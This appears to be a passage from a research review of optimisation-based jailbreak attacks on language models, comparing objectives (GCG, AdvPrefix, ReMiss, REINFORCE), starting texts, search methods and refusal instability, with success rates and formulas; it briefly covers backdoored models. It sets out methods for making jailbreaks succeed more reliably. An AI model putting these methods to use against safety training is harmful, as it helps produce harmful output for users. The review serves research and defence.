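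Zhu and colleagues report two improvements on Llama 3. When GCG searched only for the longer suffix, success rose from 16% to 70%. When it wrote the entire prompt from scratch, success rose from 14% to 80%. The abstract gives only the second pair of figures, which does not describe the ordinary suffix attack, and the version of *AdvPrefix* published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2025) keeps that pair in its abstract.

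When the attack wrote the whole prompt and the opening stayed the same, success rose to 42% on Llama 2 and 47% on Llama 3.1. It fell to 7% on Gemma 2 because 82% of the answers were unfaithful, even though refusals almost vanished. A prompt that no longer contains the original request can drift away from its meaning, and the prefix objective does nothing to prevent this.

The same judge helped to choose the openings and then scored the attacks, so the method may have favoured answers that this judge tends to score highly. Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt attacks with three other judges. On Llama 3, the success rate was between 14.5% and 38% with the usual opening and between 82% and 84% with the chosen one. The improvement therefore also appears with other judges, though its size depends on the judge.

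Zhu and colleagues also compared the answers with those of a model that had no safety restraints. A preference judge rated GCG's answers more harmful about 10% of the time with the usual opening and 30% to 50% of the time with the selected openings. Any seriously harmful information in the answers was already available on the internet.

The main limit of these success rates as evidence about controllability is that they all come from greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues did use sampling to choose the openings. They sampled many continuations from each candidate and averaged the results, a step they list as requiring the most computation. But they did not measure how often the finished prompts work when the model samples its response.

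### Comparing a harmful answer with a harmless one

Xie and colleagues argue instead that the target loss is weak because it measures only how likely the attacker's desired text is, and not how likely the harmless answer favoured by safety training is. A prompt may make the harmful answer considerably more likely and still leave a refusal far more likely than that answer.

In their account, safety training turns a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into an aligned model $\pi$ by favouring answers that earn a high reward. Outsiders rarely know the reward, but they can infer it from the change. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, Xie and colleagues define the implicit reward as

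$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if training made it less likely. They then take a harmless answer $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$, and compute the gap between them, which they call ReGap:

$$\Delta_r = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Suppose that, for a plain harmful request, safety training has made the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. The gap is then $\log 100$, or 4.6. If an adversarial suffix brings both ratios back to 1, the gap is 0, and each answer is as likely for that prompt as it was before safety training. Xie and colleagues treat a gap near or below zero as a sign of reward misspecification, meaning that the developer's reward ranks the two answers wrongly for that prompt. This fault is in the model's training, whereas the misspecification Zhu and colleagues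 describe is in the attacker's objective.

Xie and colleagues first tested ReGap on five models trained to have a backdoor, a secret suffix that reliably triggers harmful answers. The gap was below zero for about 20% of prompts without a suffix, about 40% with a backdoor suffix from one of the other models, and nearly 99% with the model's own backdoor suffix. The test shows that ReGap can detect a suffix that is known to work, but this was an easy case because they took the harmful answers from the backdoored model itself.

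Their attack, ReMiss, trains a language model to write fluent suffixes that narrow the gap. The fairest comparison is with AdvPrompter, an earlier attack with a similar training pipeline but a different objective. With one attempt per new request, ReMiss succeeded on 48.1% of requests against the larger Vicuna model and AdvPrompter on 19.5%. On Mistral the figures were 88.5% and 54.3%, and on Llama 2 only 4.8% and 1.0%. Another attack, AutoDAN, did better than ReMiss on the smaller Vicuna model, succeeding on 63.2% of requests compared with 49.0%.

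ReMiss's success rate on the larger Vicuna model was 48.1% with one attempt per request and 94.2% when any of ten attempts could succeed. A better objective had made success easier to reach, but an attacker with a single attempt would still have failed on about half of the requests. ReMiss also shares a limitation with the prefix objective, because it measures the gap for one particular harmful text, and the model may give a different harmful answer or none.

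### Scoring the answers themselves

Geisler and colleagues drop the idea of a fixed target. They let the model answer during the search, have a judge score what it wrote, and look for a prompt that raises the expected score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful answer $y$ is. If $R(y)$ is an accurate probability that the answer is harmful, the expected score equals the probability of a harmful answer on one attempt. The prompt that maximises the expected score then also minimises the ideal objective, with $\mathcal{Y}_x$ defined by the judge's criterion for harm. Geisler and colleagues call such an objective consistent, because a better value always means a stronger attack.

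The expectation runs over all possible answers, so the search has to estimate it. Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, which relies on the identity

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_{\theta} \log p(y \mid \theta)\right]$$

In words, an attacker can sample some answers, calculate how changing the prompt would affect each answer's probability, and weight those effects by the answers' scores. The identity holds when the score depends only on the answer, and the judge can be any system that returns a number.

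A few samples give a noisy estimate, so the method compares each score with the average score of the other samples. Suppose the model gives four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first answer gets a weight of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and each of the others gets $0.1 - 0.37$, or about $-0.27$. The search therefore moves towards prompts that make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all the answers are equally harmless, every weight is zero and gives the search no direction, so Geisler and colleagues add a small correction that pushes it away from all of them.

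Early in an attack, nearly every sampled answer is a refusal. The method therefore uses a small mixture of answers: a fixed example, one random sample, the greedy answer and the harmful answer with the highest probability so far, once the model has produced one. In one run on Llama 3, a random sample turned harmful at step 7 and the greedy answer at step 17. The fixed example became more likely at first, then less likely as the search moved on to answers the model produced more readily.

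Geisler and colleagues put the new objective into GCG and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), an attack that adjusts continuous token weights and then converts them into text. They changed little else and tested both attacks on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | GCG, prefix objective | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, prefix objective | PGD, REINFORCE |
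|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

These figures are not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues, who used different requests and a stricter judge. Ordinary GCG scores 35% on Llama 3 here and 13% to 16% in their experiments.

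One weakness of the GCG results is that the same judge guided the search and decided whether the attack had succeeded. A search can exploit its judge just as it exploits a fixed opening. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues used one judge to guide the search and another to measure success. The success rate still rose on every model, although only by five points on Llama 2.

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the prefix objective and 23% with REINFORCE. When the search started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given, it succeeded on 50%, but this figure covers only the requests on which the attack had already succeeded against that model. With openings chosen by AdvPrefix and the ordinary prefix objective, the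 rate was 14%. The defended model also tended to stutter late in its answers, so an answer judged harmful may not be readable or complete.

In further experiments on Llama 3, adding one random sample to the fixed opening left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the harmful answer found during the search raised it to 56%, and including the greedy answer as well raised it to 73%. The gradient mattered less than one might expect, since the attack still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when random edits replaced gradient-guided ones, as long as REINFORCE chose the best of the edited prompts.

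Each step takes more computation than in ordinary GCG, because the model has to write answers, the judge has to score them, and the search has to evaluate every candidate prompt against several long texts. Geisler and colleagues reduced this computation by scoring only the early part of each answer during the search. They also compared the attacks by running time, letting ordinary GCG run for many more steps than usual. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks still had the higher success rate for most running times. They limited some of their comparisons to 50 requests to save computation. The method requires the target model's weights.

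The formula optimises the probability that a sampled answer is harmful, but the experiments do not show how high that probability became, because Geisler and colleagues ran one trial per request and scored only the greedy answer. The GCG version also favoured candidate prompts whose greedy answer was harmful. It left the random sample out when choosing between candidates because a single sample made the choice unstable. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a small change to the prompt can make the greedy answer harmless again.

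## How the starting point and the attack seed change the prompt that is found

Even with a good objective, the prompt a search finds depends on the attack seed and on the initialisation, which is the text the search starts from. Two runs of the same search can return very different prompts, and one run may find a suffix that works on almost every attempt while another finds one that hardly ever works.

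### Why searches end in different places

GCG changes one token at a time. If a suffix has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, but only about 640,000 of them differ from the current one by a single token. A suffix is a local optimum if none of these single swaps lowers the loss. Changing two tokens together might lower it a lot, but a search that considers one swap at a time would miss this. GCG can leave a local optimum because it takes the best swap it has tried, even if that swap raises the loss slightly, but the next step can undo the change.

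The attack seed matters because GCG tests only a random subset of the promising swaps at each step. If it tests a quarter of them, two runs that start from the same suffix with different seeds make the same first swap about one time in seven. Once their swaps differ, the runs compute gradients at different suffixes and get different lists of promising swaps, so their suffixes tend to become less alike.

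The lists are also unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a larger one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's ranking combines the direction of a change with its size, so a large change in a poor direction can rank above a smaller one in a good direction.

Most searches also stop well before they run out of improvements. Some stop after a fixed number of steps, and others stop as soon as the model's answer passes a quick check, such as containing no refusal phrases. The first suffix to pass may work only some of the time when the model samples its answer. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the final suffixes from several GCG-type searches had substantially higher losses than the best suffixes they could find.

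### Variation between searches and within a prompt

Two sources of chance affect an attack that someone runs from the beginning. The search may find a good or a bad prompt, and the model may then comply or refuse when it receives that prompt. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates them. Let $S$ be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the per-attempt success probability of the prompt that the search found. Then

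$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much prompts from different searches differ in strength. The other term is the average variance that remains when the attacker keeps one prompt and sends it repeatedly.

Suppose three searches produce prompts with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the variance between searches is 0.107. The values of $p(1-p)$ are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so the average variance within a prompt is 0.143. The two add up to a total variance of 0.25.

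The total variance alone doesn't show how much of it is between searches, because any success-or-failure outcome with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. All of that variance would be within prompts if three prompts each worked half the time, but it would all be between searches if a search returned a perfect prompt on half of its runs and a useless one on the other half. A researcher who makes one attempt per search can't tell these cases apart, but one who makes two attempts per prompt can begin to. In the example, both attempts succeed 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% if every prompt had a $p$ of 0.5. The difference, 0.107, is the variance between searches.

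The two sources of variance are reduced in different ways. An attacker who ran all three searches and could recognise the strongest prompt would keep only that one, removing the variance between searches and leaving 0.09. The remaining variance comes from the sampling seed, and choosing among finished prompts can't remove it unless one of them has a $p$ of 0 or 1. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, every prompt has a $p$ of 0 or 1 for a given request, so all the variance is between searches.

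Papers on search methods rarely report $p$ for individual prompts. In the more careful ones, researchers rerun the search with a few attack seeds and give the standard deviation of the ASR. When the test set is large, this variation comes mostly from differences between searches. If a researcher tests one suffix once on each of 200 requests, randomness in the model's answers adds a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 percentage points to the ASR, so a much larger spread probably comes from the search.

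### Changing the starting text

The original GCG started from an uninformative string, such as one symbol repeated many times. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) started the search from four such strings for the same request, and the loss fell at different speeds. It fell fastest when they started from a suffix that an earlier search had found for a different request. They suggest that attacks on different requests have something in common, so a search for one can reuse part of what a search for another found.

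They then tested the reused suffix on 50 requests against Llama 2. GCG's success rate rose from 54% to 68%, and the average number of steps fell from 510 to 64. The drop in steps is large, although it leaves out the work of finding the first suffix. The rise in success is only seven requests, and Jia and colleagues give one figure per condition, so the attack seed could account for some of the increase. Their full method, I-GCG, which also uses a different target opening and changes several tokens per step, succeeded on all 50 requests.

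In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why reuse helps. They divide prompts into a refusal subspace and a compliance subspace, according to how the model responds, and study how an attack moves a prompt from one to the other. They compare the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, with and without the attack. On Llama 2, the direction of the average difference changed little during a GCG search. Its cosine similarity between any two stages they compared was at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

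If searches for different requests all move in the same direction, a starting text that is already further in that direction should need fewer steps. LeVi and colleagues use the loss before the first step to estimate how far along a text is. For each request, they ranked 18 starting texts by this initial loss and by the number of steps to success. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.74 on Llama 2 and somewhat weaker on Vicuna.

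They next ran GCG on 50 requests against Llama 2 with several kinds of starting text.

| Starting text | Success (%) | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22 | 340 |
| One repeated symbol | 50 | 185 |
| Reused suffix, picked at random from 25 | 78 | 122 |
| Reused suffix with the lowest initial loss of the 25 | 100 | 2 |

The last two rows use the same 25 suffixes, so the difference between them comes from the selection. Choosing among five suffixes did almost as well, at 98%. A single starting suffix, optimised on many requests at once, reached only 58%.

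These gaps are probably larger than in ordinary use, because LeVi and colleagues let GCG test far fewer swaps per step than usual to bring out the effect of the starting text. On Vicuna, which resists attacks less, every starting text led to success on at least 96% of requests. The success rates also come from a keyword rule, so the low initial loss predicts how soon the model stops refusing, which is easier to predict than whether its answer will be useful.

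Starting from a well-chosen suffix could also make the attack seed matter less, because a search that finishes in two steps has little chance to move far from its starting point. LeVi and colleagues did not test this in their main comparison, which gives one success rate per starting text. They warn that such starts may make the attacks less varied. Models that developers train on these attacks may then learn to resist only a narrow group of them.

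Xu and colleagues asked whether a better search would succeed from any starting text. At first, their method, TAO-Attack, rewards the target opening and penalises refusals after it. Once the model produces the opening, the search penalises harmless continuations instead. It also chooses token swaps by direction first and size second. The table compares TAO-Attack with I-GCG from three starting texts, each a different symbol repeated.

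| Starting text | I-GCG success (%) | I-GCG average steps | TAO-Attack success (%) | TAO-Attack average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 65 | 611 | 95 | 201 |
| Symbol 2 | 60 | 666 | 90 | 326 |
| Symbol 3 | 65 | 582 | 100 | 243 |

Xu and colleagues do not state how many requests this test used. All the rates are multiples of 5, and a related test with the same setup used 20 requests, so a gap of five points is probably a single request. On that assumption, I-GCG succeeded on 13, 12 and 13 requests from the three starting texts, and TAO-Attack on 19, 18 and 20. The differences between starting texts are too small to show whether either method is sensitive to its start, or whether TAO-Attack is more sensitive because its rates cover a wider range. TAO-Attack succeeded on six or seven more requests than I-GCG from every start, which is harder to attribute to chance. A larger test on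 Llama 2 with a fixed start also favoured TAO-Attack, by 92% to 68%. Both methods reached 100% when they started from a reused suffix, so a good start can hide the difference between a strong search and a weaker one.

Changing the starting text is also different from changing the attack seed. A researcher who runs the attack once from each of three strings has tested three initialisations but has not measured how much the result varies between runs from the same string.

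Xu and colleagues prove that choosing swaps by direction limits how much the estimated progress can vary between possible swaps within a single step. In their experiments, the loss fell faster and varied less across successful attacks than with a version of GCG that also picks swaps at random. However, that variation is between different requests, and a steadier step does not guarantee that two complete searches end with equally good prompts. Adding only the direction rule to GCG raised the success rate from 55% to 65%, probably a difference of two requests out of 20.

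### Strong and weak suffixes from the same method

Suffixes found by the same method can vary widely in how many requests they work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers optimised each suffix for one request and then tried it on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

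This spread reflects differences between requests as well as between search paths, so it does not isolate the effect of the attack seed. It also measures how widely a suffix works, which the researchers call universality, and a suffix that works reliably on its own request can still be useless on others. But all the suffixes came from the same method, model and type of objective, so studying only one of them could give a very misleading impression of GCG.

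The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention layers. Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. When they copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into matching failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. The suffix therefore affects whether the attack works mainly through these few tokens.

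To compare suffixes, they measured how much of the attention output at the last marker comes from the suffix. If $a$ is the whole output, a vector, and $a_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part from the suffix, the dominance score is

$$D = \frac{\langle a_{\text{suffix}},\, a \rangle}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. A suffix with a score near 1 supplies almost everything the marker receives, so the harmful request has little influence. This is called hijacking. GCG suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks.

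Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in one of the most informative layers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The relationship remained among attempts that ended in a refusal, so it isn't just a consequence of success. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, so hijacking is an important part of the explanation, but most of the difference between strong and weak suffixes remains unexplained.

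The researchers tested the idea by adding a reward for hijacking to GCG's objective and running the search on ten requests with three attack seeds each. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5. The margins of error grew on the first two models and shrank slightly on the third. The averages pool all ten requests, so we can't tell from them whether reruns on the same request became more alike. Starting ordinary GCG from a handwritten jailbreak mostly gave a similar improvement and also increased hijacking from the outset, which may be one reason the starting text matters.

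A defender can use the same finding. The researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the markers while the model was running. A set of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time then succeeded only 9% of the time on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

### Removing unnecessary demands from the objective

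A change to the objective produces the clearest reduction in spread. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree with Zhu and colleagues that the usual objective is overconstrained. They add that the prompt includes no request for the chosen opening, yet the search has to match every token of it. They therefore state the opening in the prompt and score only its essential first tokens, so the search only has to overcome the refusal.

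Researchers searched for one adversarial prompt using 20 requests, tested it on 200, and repeated the experiment three times. With Llama 3 as the source model (the model the search runs on), an adapted version of GCG succeeded on an average of 31.5% of requests, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. A new objective raised the average to 85.2% and cut the standard deviation to 0.3 points. On Llama 2, the average rose from 50.8% to 77.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 14.7 to 1.5 points.

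Three runs with an average of 85.2% could still have a standard deviation of about 26 points if two succeeded completely and one did much worse, so the small spread can't be explained by success rates having less room to vary near 100%. Yang and colleagues also tried each half of the change alone on Llama 3, and the three runs gave similar results only when both halves were combined. Stating the opening in the prompt gave a success rate of 51.0% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, and scoring fewer tokens gave 25.8% with a standard deviation of 19.6 points.

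Three runs are very few for measuring a spread. If results follow a normal distribution, a standard test finds a significant difference between two groups of three runs only when one group's standard deviation is more than about six times the other's. On the source models, the standard deviation fell by factors of about 90 and 10, so both reductions are significant by this test. But the results may not follow a normal distribution, because some searches may fail outright while the rest do well. If one search in five failed, three runs would still all succeed about half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the new objective made typical runs more alike, but weak evidence that bad runs no longer occur.

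The improvement in consistency did not carry over to every model. When Yang and colleagues used the prompts from Llama 3 against seven other models, the average success rate rose on all of them, but the standard deviation fell on only three. On the open model Yi 1.5, the average rose from 24.0% to 58.8% and the standard deviation from 7.0 to 22.3. Prompts from different runs can evidently work equally well on the model used for the search but very unequally on another. An attacker who has no access to the target model's weights and searches on a surrogate may therefore get consistent results on the surrogate but not on the target.

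### Keeping several search paths alive

Xiao and colleagues use the variation between search results to choose a better prompt. Their method, BOSS, replaces one long search with several short ones that start from the same text and differ only in their random choices. It then continues searching from the most promising suffixes and chooses the final one from all those it has found, using no more steps in total than the original search.

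In the earlier example, a search is equally likely to return a prompt with a $p$ of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. If an attacker runs three independent searches and keeps the best prompt, the average $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and the variance between repetitions of the whole procedure falls from 0.107 to 0.047. This assumes that the attacker can tell which prompt is best.

BOSS has to evaluate prompts by their losses on the source model, which can be misleading. Xiao and colleagues argue that the average loss over many requests is a particularly poor guide, because it can keep falling as losses drop on requests that already succeed, while losses on difficult ones don't improve. They therefore also consider how many requests have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest ones.

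They added BOSS to GCG, I-GCG and Yang and colleagues' method (which they call GJO), and ran each version with three attack seeds. The table gives the ASR and its standard deviation on Llama 2, the source model.

| Search method | Without BOSS (%) | With BOSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7 ± 1.2 | 78.7 ± 3.5 |
| I-GCG | 29.8 ± 0.6 | 66.8 ± 2.1 |
| GJO | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |

The averages rose by 18 to 37 points, far more than the variation between runs. The standard deviations also rose in all three cases, by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Three runs are too few to conclude that BOSS makes results less repeatable, but the source model results give no sign that it makes them more repeatable. On seven other models, BOSS raised the overall average from 52.5–59.1% to about 70%. The standard deviation of that average fell for GCG and I-GCG and rose for GJO, again by too little to be conclusive.

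Using more search paths did not always help. With the total number of steps fixed, success generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, probably because each path received too few steps. The choice of which suffixes to continue also mattered. With I-GCG on Qwen 2, one partial version of the method averaged 40.8% success with a standard deviation of 30.9 points, while the complete version averaged 80.0% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Keeping several paths is therefore not enough for stable results if the final selection is poor.

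Xiao and colleagues also measure consistency with BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's representation of their words. They score each answer against the benchmark's target response. The average score over the seven other models rose from 62.3 to 67.7 for GCG and from 62.1 to 68.5 for I-GCG, and barely changed for GJO. On Qwen 2, the score for GJO fell from 69.4 to 62.0.

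This measure compares answers with a reference text and not with each other, so it does not show whether an attack gives the same answer twice. It can also rise because the model refuses less often, since a refusal is unlikely to resemble the reference. The test prompts also told the model which opening to use, so any answer that followed the instruction would share some wording with the reference. A direct test would rerun the same prompt and compare the successful answers.

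Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Yi 1.5 as the source model, but the standard deviations in that table are unusable because, according to its caption, they are all placeholders. The averages may still be informative, and they again favour BOSS. The caption does not cover the Llama 2 results, but it is a reason to want them confirmed.

Those results also differ from Yang and colleagues' on how much GCG varies without improvements. Both groups ran three searches on Llama 2 and tested the prompts on 200 requests from the same benchmark, with the same judge. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 14.7 points for their adapted GCG, while Xiao and colleagues found 1.2 points for theirs. The two versions differed in several ways, including the length of the adversarial text, so the spread between attack seeds seems to depend on implementation details. The BOSS experiment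 also could not have shown much reduction in spread, because its baseline varied by only about one point.

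## Why the same prompt gets different answers

When the search ends, the attacker has a fixed prompt, but sending it again can still produce a different answer. The sampling seed or the temperature may have changed. The application may use a different system prompt, the instructions that the model's operator places before the user's text. Or the hardware may have rounded its calculations differently.

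Changing the temperature or the system prompt changes the probability distribution over answers, and with it the per-attempt success probability $p$. Changing the sampling seed draws another answer from the same distribution. Rounding shifts the token probabilities very slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models respond to harmful requests without any jailbreak. The experiment used 876 requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

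Larsen describes these changes as flips between refusing and complying, which is a little too strong because moves from a refusal to a partial answer also count. The average flip rate across models was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen treated partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen treated them as refusals. Mistakes by the judge also explain some of the flips. On two of the models, keeping only the answers that two judges labelled the same way reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the flips this removed may have been real, since judges tend to disagree about borderline answers, so judge error probably accounts for at most a third of the flips.

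The 20 runs vary both seed and temperature. To separate the two, the next table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

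Sampling made every model less consistent, although Qwen 3 changed little above a temperature of 0.3. Models that became less consistent did not necessarily comply more often. Llama 3.1 had its lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0% of answers, at temperature 1, perhaps because some of the text was too incoherent to count as help.

A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, five runs have about a 5% chance of including a flip, and 20 runs have about an 18% chance. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

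The requests each model complied with most often also got the least stable answers. This is expected because the models refuse most requests nearly every time, so any extra compliance brings a request closer to an even split between complying and refusing. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm than on copyright.

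The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, although Larsen did not test any. An attack that raises $p$ from almost zero to one half takes the outcome from highly predictable to as unpredictable as it can be. The outcome becomes predictable again only if the attack brings $p$ close to 1.

### Variation at temperature 0

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, yet 5% to 12% of requests still changed label, as the first row of the table shows. Larsen found that Llama 3.1's answers matched exactly across seeds in 73.4% of cases and Qwen 2.5's in only 17.6%. When Llama 3.1's answers were identical, the judge changed its label in only 0.2% of cases, so the judge was not the cause of that model's label changes. Larsen names rounding on graphics processors as the likely cause, but did not rerun the experiment with settings that force repeatable calculations.

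Rounding can change the answer to the same prompt because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A processor that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the token scores by tiny amounts. If the two best tokens are nearly tied, greedy decoding may then pick the other one, and every later token depends on that choice.

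Most of these changes affect the wording but not whether the model refuses. Qwen 2.5 rarely repeated an answer exactly, but more than 90% of requests kept the same label. A label changes only if the near tie occurs where a refusal and a compliant answer diverge.

Commercial services also give different answers to the same prompt. The exact-match rates given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (98.5%) come from harmless questions because, as Monteuuis and colleagues explain, testing jailbreaks would have broken the provider's terms of service. The questions ranged from simple facts and arithmetic to code, logic puzzles and a haiku, and how much the answers varied depended on both the question and the model. A single changed comma breaks an exact match, so these rates are a poor guide to how often either model would switch between refusing and complying.

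This kind of noise can mislead researchers who count attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that it affected their own experiment. For one attack, they had sent the same prompt 100 times per request, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The 100 answers differed only because of how the software grouped requests for processing, so they amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. Counting them as independent attempts gave a success rate that did not describe any real attacker. They changed the temperature to 1, which made each answer a separate draw, and reran all the experiments.

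As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. After the correction, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio does not always indicate a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same stock refusal each time. A high ratio isn't conclusive either, since Larsen's results for Qwen 2.5 suggest that rounding alone can produce many different texts that nearly all lead to the same verdict.

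### The system prompt

An attacker may build a prompt against a model in its default state and then use it on an application that has given the same model a role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested this with three attacks, seven open models and 50 harmful requests. The researchers built each attack against the default model, then sent the finished prompts unchanged to the same model with system prompts that described a personality trait, such as openness or agreeableness. They used greedy decoding so that random sampling could not cause differences between the answers. Without an attack, none of the models complied with any request under any of these system prompts.

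The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where an attack that searches using token probabilities succeeded on 2% of requests against the default model and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. But AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person.

At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but half of those increases were only two or four percentage points, equivalent to one or two requests. No trait was safe or unsafe in general. For example, the conscientious personality greatly helped the first attack on Llama 2 7B but left AutoDAN's success rate on that model at 16%.

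Ordinary job roles had similar effects. The researchers repeated the token-probability attack on Llama 2 7B with each of 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as an English tutor and a data analyst. None of the descriptions concerned safety, but the attack's success rate ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with 2% in the default state.

Both the meaning and the wording of the system prompt seem to affect how often attacks succeed. On Llama 2 13B, the five personality traits kept the same order from most to least vulnerable when each description was paraphrased ten ways, which suggests that meaning has a consistent effect. However, for every trait, attacks succeeded more often on average with the paraphrases than with the original wording. For agreeableness, the success rate was 6% with the original wording and averaged 18% with the paraphrases.

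Some of this effect is visible before the model writes anything. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Llama 2 13B's internal activations just before it began to answer. The classifier almost perfectly separated the attacks that would succeed from those that would fail, and the system prompts with the highest success rates also had the highest average classifier scores. The activations therefore predict the outcome, but this result doesn't show that they cause it.

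The study also compared the effect of the model's state when the attack was built with the effect of its state when it answered. The researchers reran the token-probability search with the personality prompt already in place and scored the answers with a keyword rule. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate ranged from 2% to 56% depending on the model's state when it answered. Including the personality during the search changed the success rate by at most 12 percentage points on any model.

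This is good evidence that the state at answer time matters, but weaker evidence that the state during the search does not. About 80% of the suffixes were identical whether or not the search included the personality, so the test mostly compared identical prompts. It also covered only one attack. A search that adapted more closely to the system prompt might have benefited more from including it.

Greedy decoding may exaggerate the differences between system prompts. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 52% and a compliant one 48%. Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses. If a new system prompt shifts five percentage points from the refusal to the compliant opening, the model always complies. With sampling, the same shift only raises the probability of the compliant opening from 48% to 53%.

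The token-probability attack on Llama 2 7B fits this explanation. Its success rates under the different system prompts moved closer together as the temperature rose, and the default rate increased from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. But AutoDAN's rates were similar at temperature 0 and spread apart at higher temperatures, so near ties cannot be the whole explanation.

### Success over many varied attempts

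Best-of-N jailbreaking, the random-edit attack from 2024, exploits a model's inconsistency. Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 edited versions of each of 159 requests. They got at least one harmful answer for 78% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% with GPT-4o. With one unedited attempt per request, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6%.

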